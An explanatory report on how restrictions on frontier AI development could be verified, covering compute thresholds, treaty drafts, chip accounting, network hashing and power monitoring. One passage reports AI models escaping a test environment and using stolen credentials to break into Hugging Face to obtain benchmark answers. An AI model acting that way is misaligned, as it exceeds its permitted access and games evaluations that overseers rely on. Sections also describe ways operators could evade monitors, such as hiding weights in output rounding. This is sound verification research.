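# Verifying compliance with AI development restrictions, and how verification regimes change after a breach

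## AI development restrictions and what it means to verify them

An AI development restriction is a rule or promise that limits how a company or country builds advanced AI systems. It may limit the chips a developer can buy or the size of the system it can train, or require the developer to run tests and report the results. Verification refers to the methods one party uses to check that another is complying. Arms control inspectors have done this for decades with missiles and uranium. AI inspectors would mostly have to check computation inside data centers, and the methods for doing so are new. A verification regime consists of the rules, inspectors, technical methods and decision procedures used to check compliance. Regimes change over time, often after a breach, which is an act that violates a rule or public commitment.

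### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. It is a neural network, which uses a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters start out random. In the first and usually longest stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (fragments of text) through the network, which predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In later stages, the model trains on worked examples and on tasks where it is rewarded for success, such as writing code that passes tests. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

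Training computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of their peak would finish that training run in about 90 days.

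Raw chip counts are misleading because newer chips are faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts. A rule can set its compute threshold, the level above which it applies, in total FLOP or in units of hardware capacity (FLOP/s or H100-equivalents). Total FLOP measures the computation in a completed or planned training run, while the capacity units measure what an owner's hardware could do.

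*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists data, algorithms and computing power (compute) as the three main drivers of AI progress. Data and algorithms are hard to monitor because a dataset fits on a few drives and a researcher who knows a better training method can take it across a border. Chips are easier to monitor because they are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool. Production is also concentrated in a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. An inspector who could count chips at those few factories would know a good deal before looking for any data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that powerful AI would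 probably kill everyone if built under current conditions, recommends in the *Summary* of its verification research that monitors track chips first, because many data centers train no AI.

Counting and locating chips doesn't show how they are used, since most chips that run AI models can also train them. Training compute is also, as MIRI concedes, an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause progress even if it sat below today's usual level, because developers would keep getting more from the same hardware through better data and algorithms. The draft agreement that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines therefore pairs chip controls with restrictions on research itself. Research is harder to detect than chips, but it leaves some traces because testing new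 ideas requires compute and few people can advance the frontier.

### Four kinds of restriction

Export controls are the most forceful restrictions. US companies need a license to sell advanced AI chips to many foreign buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In mid-2026 the controls were applied to models too. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials saw similar capabilities in it. These controls restrict who may have a chip or a model, but not how large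 a model an American company trains at home.

A second group consists of laws that impose reporting or safety duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and New York has a similar law. None of these laws limits the size or speed of AI development. Some lawmakers evidently see that as a gap. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged AI companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development.

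Companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI pledges in its safety policy to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk tier, until the company can build better controls. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised new outside checks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon pledged to adopt one of them. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

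The remaining kind of restriction has only been proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, with measures ranging from on-site inspectors to caps on chip production. Finke treats a cap on training compute as the standard design and assumes the signatories would be NATO's members and China.

No binding international limit on AI development existed in early December 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cap development. The United States and China came closest to discussing limits at a series of summits in 2026. In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent later said the two countries would use it to warn each other of serious incidents, alongside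 a dialogue on how to test models before release; Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November 20 Trump had shifted his position and announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that nobody had given details of their content, their timing or how they would apply. The two leaders did agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but this concerns the use of AI rather than its development, and Bessent said competition between the two countries would continue unaffected.

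### Verification, enforcement and breach

Verification detects a breach, and enforcement stops, reverses or punishes it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into rules, institutions that settle disputes and penalize violations, and technical mechanisms. Technical mechanisms can serve both purposes. A tamper-proof camera in a data center only observes, while a chip that stops working unless its owner renews a license also enforces the rule without a tribunal.

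Agreements between great powers may have very little enforcement behind them. The options in the literature Finke surveys are sanctions, referral to the United Nations Security Council, or a more ambitious design in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Finke plans for the case where no such keys exist and countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. Compliance then depends mostly on verification, because a breach damages a country's reputation only if someone can demonstrate it.

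The consequences of a breach also depend on whether the broken rule was law. US export controls mostly carry strict liability, so an exporter can violate them without knowing it. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison. Breaking a promise carries no set penalty, and the company that made the promise usually judges whether it has broken it.

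OpenAI's pledge to pause shows how hard it can be to establish a breach, even when the incident is public. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a benchmark. Nolan reported that several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's own "critical" line. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, and no outside body had the authority to decide. California's law narrows this gap somewhat by allowing civil penalties for large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks.

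### Who checks whom

No government can order another to admit inspectors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying, and they argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on it. Each state also wants to protect its own secrets. One of their schemes addresses this by installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center, checked by both sides, where computations can confirm a claim without exposing the model. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they judge that states could verify rules for AI development in data centers within a few years, given a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because they see severe political obstacles.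 The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in November is close to this harder category.

A government can check a company on its own territory more easily than it can check another state, because it can demand records, question staff and prosecute. MIRI observes that many tools designed for treaties would also help domestic regulators, though some would be overkill, since companies tend to be less adversarial than rival states and less willing to break the law.

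The outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 would have "employee-like access", which is more than most regulators get, but only because the company grants it. They could report a problem but could not force the company to fix it. Their findings may satisfy customers or a domestic regulator. A foreign government would have less reason to trust an evaluator picked by an American company, so company-level checks cannot simply substitute for checks between states.

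### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

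akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which a GitHub user captured that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so the statement speaks for staff at American companies and most heavily for one of them. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The companies themselves were more guarded. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the government, Anthropic welcomed the agreement, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

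The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how far the signatories differ. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right target. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted more clarity on what the "ability to deliberately pace" means.

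Other reservations concerned power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted, citing regulatory capture and distrust of governments. Two more OpenAI employees raised points directly relevant to verification. Brandon Houghton argued that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems that independent reviewers could not examine. Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and would accept a slowdown only if it were enforceable and gave no advantage to countries that stayed out.

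Moore's condition follows from the structure of the problem, which the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each of two rivals prefers both slowing down to both racing, but would most like to race while the other slows and least like to slow alone. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, and exchanging promises doesn't change that. Verification helps if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond. The cheater then gains only a short head start and loses the slowdown it also wanted, so keeping the deal can be the better option.

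This is why people who doubt the case for pacing may still want verification tools. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, were unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. Yet in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues backed faster development of verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties".

The United States and China distrust each other. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed slower development in September, Chinese experts quoted in *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, described the debate as a packaged effort to contain China. Americans fear losing their lead. Parrack argued in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026) that this fear is overdone because the real American advantage is having about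 nine times as much AI compute as China, which matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a hidden project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other country would have less time to react. In one worked example, the pause remains sustainable for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the shrinking time to react is a reason to build the monitoring before a pause begins.

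## Writing a restriction that can be checked

### What to limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) limit compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. They would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the finished model comes too late for a treaty meant to stop dangerous models from existing. Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft, points out in *The Closing Window* that weights are easy to copy, so a country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A developer can estimate compute in advance, however, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the hardware.

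The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. The cluster rule helps enforce the training limit, since anyone using unmonitored hardware would need years to reach it. A simple chip count would be easy to evade, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, if they work together over a network, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second. A separate limit on total memory makes it harder to split a large model across small clusters.

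The draft also restricts research. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors can check the training code for unfamiliar methods. Finding one would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Domestic regulators have more options because they can put auditors inside companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest limiting how companies divide their compute. A company might have to use at least 70 percent to run models for outside customers and 25 percent for safety work. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge what counts. Another option is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Ideally, they would cap risk itself, with outside assessors estimating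 how much each company adds to the chance of a catastrophe, but they concede that such estimates are subjective and that a bad government could abuse them. Rival states would have even more trouble agreeing on the estimates.

### Thresholds in four proposals and in current law

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give numbers. One is the MIRI draft. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table compares the four with current law, with limits on hardware speed converted into H100 equivalents.

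| Rule | Bans training above | Duties or licensing start at | Hardware limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |
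| EU AI Act | No ban | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
| California, New York and Illinois | No ban | 10²⁶ FLOP | – |

The strict limits differ by a factor of 1,000 because they serve different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, so they chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. One of these was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its signatories scrap existing warships, as a precedent for a limit below the current maximum. A limit of 10²⁷ would leave most developers room to use more compute. As of July 2026, only a handful of models exceeded even 10²⁶, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

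The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers extra duties. The three American states use 10²⁶, as did a federal reporting order that has since been revoked. The 2026 federal order on a voluntary framework contains no number and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. Illinois has passed its law, but most of its duties, including annual audits, start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

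Two drafting details affect how easy these laws are to check. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change toward its threshold, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting one project into stages. New York's definition also covers developers who have started training and intend to pass the threshold, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. A regulator can therefore act before the run ends.

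### Converting a threshold into chips and days

The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold equals the threshold divided by the cluster's actual speed, which is the number of chips times the peak speed of each chip times the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. For example, 1,000 H100s, each running at 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each second. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

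| Training compute | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A low threshold leaves little time to catch a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP between two monthly inspections. The table also shows that the hardware cap in *A Narrow Path* is stricter than its training limit. A developer held to 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

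These figures depend on the assumed utilization and number format. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, compared with 18 days and five years under the table's assumptions. Their times are shorter because they assume 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Their draft counts the raw number of operations or the equivalent in the standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that switching formats doesn't shrink the total.

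Utilization is harder to determine than chip speed. *Thomson*, a 2026 report on a family of language models, shows how a developer calculates compute under the EU's method. In one short stage, 16 Nvidia B200 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent of a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Utilization in other stages reached 85 percent. For the largest model, *Thomson* (2026) gives a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat 30 percent would have implied. Even at full utilization, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A developer that far under the limit can prove compliance with just its chip count and running time, but one close to the limit has to open its logs to show its utilization.

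### What developers must declare

Under the MIRI draft, each country has 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, it must hand over all training code, access to the data and an estimate of total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

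*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reverses the default by allowing a run to go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can give itself more time. An overstretched agency would stall research under the first version and let runs go ahead unexamined under the second.

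Current law relies mostly on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's regime nor the former US executive order included an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Regulators therefore have to rely on the developer's own calculation of whether a run crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

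Asking for more information risks exposing secrets unrelated to compliance. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, a monitor might need chip inventories, network layouts, utilization, traffic and details of the workload to confirm that a run stayed below a threshold. The same records could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its compute and which sites support military work. The article therefore argues that the finding on compliance should be separable from all other information, and that the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors kept. It concedes that whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state is conjecture. The *Thomson* arithmetic suggests a partial solution, since chip counts and running times reveal less than full logs and are enough when a run is well under the limit.

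### Why thresholds fall

Because of the gains in data and algorithms that Finke pointed to, a compute threshold written today will cover less danger each year. Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, and Barnett cites studies ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. It found a median of about tenfold, but the cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

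Even at the threefold rate, a fixed threshold soon becomes too high. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, or 1,000 H100s for 29 days. After four years, it would take 1/81 of that compute, which 12 H100s could supply in the same time. Inspectors would not monitor those 12 chips, because they fall below the 16-chip line. At tenfold a year, the number of chips needed would fall below the line in under two years.

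A cap might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from growing compute rather than a steady flow of new ideas, because some of the most important innovations help mainly at large scale. If that is right, limiting compute would also hold back some algorithmic progress. But the evidence comes from a period of rapid growth, and nobody has observed the field under a cap.

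Distributed training is a separate problem because a developer who can link small clusters over long distances does not need a large data center. For example, 63 permitted clusters of 16 H100s have about the same computing power as one cluster of 1,000. Splitting the work wastes some compute, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a state could easily tolerate a loss of, say, 30 percent. Barnett lists several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their maximum size, and having internet providers help spot suspicious traffic, though a capable adversary might evade that detection.

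Both trends push governments to monitor smaller sites, and there are many more of those. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates rise to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would multiply the number of sites to check by between 8 and 90. Most of these data centers probably do no AI training, but inspectors would have to confirm that. Smaller sites are also harder to find, and satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts.

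### Three inspections or seven

No threshold removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and some cases could be settled only by visiting the site. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

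Neither number came from a technical expert, according to War on the Rocks. Each inspection would reassure one side but also let it spy on the other, and each government had made a political judgment about how to balance the two. Better seismology could have reduced the number of ambiguous tremors, but someone would still have had to decide how many to leave uninspected. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language as well as whether to allow three inspections or seven. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks. They did not agree to cap underground tests until 1974, when they set the limit at 150 kilotons.

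Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. They could cover only the clusters they are confident of finding, as the 1963 treaty covered only the tests that were easier to detect, or they could include small clusters and accept that some will go undetected. The MIRI draft includes small clusters, and it says its 16-chip rule would probably be hard to enforce. It also describes a staged alternative in which countries declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but cheaters could use the delay to hide chips.

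Negotiators of AI restrictions can roughly quantify the uncertainty they are accepting, an advantage over negotiators in 1963. A government that tolerates 1,000 unaccounted-for H100s in a rival's territory accepts that the rival could secretly complete about a dozen 10²⁴ FLOP training runs a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the government thinks such a run would be, which inspections cannot determine.

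### Changing the number

The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed compute threshold catches more developers over time. Mondaq reports projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators who want to regulate only the frontier must therefore keep raising the threshold, while treaty drafters who want to prevent a given capability must lower it.

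In the EU, one proposal would raise the compute threshold to 10²⁶ with periodic reviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act permits such changes but has no formula for making them automatically. California's law provides for annual updates to its definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An earlier California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body set the threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

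The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China each hold a veto there. Either country could therefore undo a tighter limit by withholding approval. In the variant treaty, a majority of a 15-member council decides, so no single country can block a change, but great powers may be less willing to join. Writing a schedule of reductions into the agreement would avoid some of these disputes, because a government would have to win support to stop a reduction. But a schedule set in advance cannot account for sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

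### Whether compute is a good stand-in for danger

Compute thresholds have gaps, as their critics rightly point out. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which uses inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one imposes duties based on inference. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but a 2026 amendment dropped that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the law (2025).

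These objections are strongest against using a fixed number as a safety guarantee, because a model may be dangerous below 10²⁶ FLOP or harmless above it. The objections are weaker against using compute to decide whom to inspect, because a regulator can then test the model itself. The EU's rule already works roughly this way, since crossing its threshold creates a presumption of risk and a duty to assess it.

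The objection is more serious for a treaty that bans training outright, because a finding of full compliance is worthless if a state has built a dangerous model below the limit. The measures in the MIRI draft that are meant to prevent this are a low limit, restrictions on research, and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to show whether capabilities are rising at a given level of compute. The monitoring matters most for setting the limit, because it gives the parties evidence for lowering it before a dangerous model can be trained below it. It works only for declared runs, and only while dangerous capabilities come mainly from training. If long inference on an existing model were enough to produce those capabilities, inspectors would have to monitor what chips run after training ends, which would be hard because a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train.

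## Inspecting declared data centers

When a country declares a data center, it also declares what the chips there are doing. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work ran and followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals. The second is harder because an operator can produce the inputs and outputs of a job to show that it ran, but has no document that would rule out other jobs.

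Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of jobs, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to have allowed a violation. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of them to rule out one such run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99 percent.

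### Counting chips and guarding the site

Inspectors start from the declared list of chips and serial numbers. They visit the site, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already keep some supporting records for commercial reasons, including logs of hardware configurations, chip-hours, power draw and network use. Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up a register and start counting within a year if they agreed to admit inspectors. A count proves that the declared chips were there that day, but it can't rule out others at a hidden site.

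Inspectors can cover the time between visits by putting tamper-evident seals on servers, pointing cameras at the racks and monitoring the gates that equipment passes through. The START nuclear treaty is a precedent for continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart estimate that joint monitoring of gates would take less than two years to arrange, and that tamper-evident hardware would take one to five years.

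Maintenance makes seals less useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's experience training Llama 3, when hardware failed unexpectedly about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about five failures a day, and each would give technicians a reason to open a sealed server. Inspectors would need to record every replacement and track the removed chip, or the operator could use repairs to take chips off the site.

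### Tapping the network

Inspectors can monitor traffic between chips, which is heavy during a large training run. They can also monitor what leaves the building, since a run's results have to leave before anyone elsewhere can use them.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. It computes hashes of all the data that pass through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. The inspector can then pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Passive optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the hashes are correct, without either having to trust the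 other's processors.

The hashes prevent the operator from rewriting the record after learning what inspectors want to see. The operator could still run a secret job, but getting the results out would be harder. One remaining way is to hide them in ordinary answers to users. Because of rounding, the same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so a checker has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator can encode a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software meant to do that for a large production model. The tapping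 device is still only a design, although financial and military networks already use similar components. It would also fail if the site had another way to communicate, such as a concealed radio.

Inspectors can also limit data traffic between chips inside the building. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. The slow links could carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange during ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors could enforce this limit with existing network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The limit might also block permitted work on images or video, and it would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

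### Measuring power

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the supply cable gives a rough indication of how much a chip has computed, and the operator cannot falsify the reading through software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that one operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. A cheater can therefore run the declared job in a way that uses little energy and run a secret job with the energy saved.

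They calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the declared format. Suppose the declared job uses a standard 16-bit format and takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, while the secret job uses a cheaper 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. Two limits apply:

- **Energy:** the hidden work can be at most about 2.13h + 0.26. The first term reflects uncertainty about the energy cost of the declared job, and the second reflects uncertainty about idle power.
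- **Time:** the hidden work has to fit into the remaining capacity, so it can be at most 2(1 − h).

The cheater's best choice is h = 0.42, where the two limits meet at about 1.16. A meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared-format capacity. This upper bound is cautious because it assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheater at once. The schedule that Kimpson and colleagues built to test the bound hid at least 41 percent, which is still far too much for compute accounting.

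Power readings are more useful for identifying the type of work. In a typical large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings per second. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train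 an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

These results come from simulated power data, not a real site, and other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. They still help fill a gap, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already produce to identify training with 98 percent accuracy across nine chip types. Accuracy fell to 43 percent against one disguise that was absent from the classifier's training data. The operator also controls the hardware that produces these readings.

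### Recognizing permitted work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) trained a monitor to recognize only permitted work, so it did not need examples of every possible disguise. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded the current while the chip was idle, processed prompts or generated text. The monitor flagged any current that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways it had not encountered before. It also caught all 188 training episodes inserted between stretches of declared work, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

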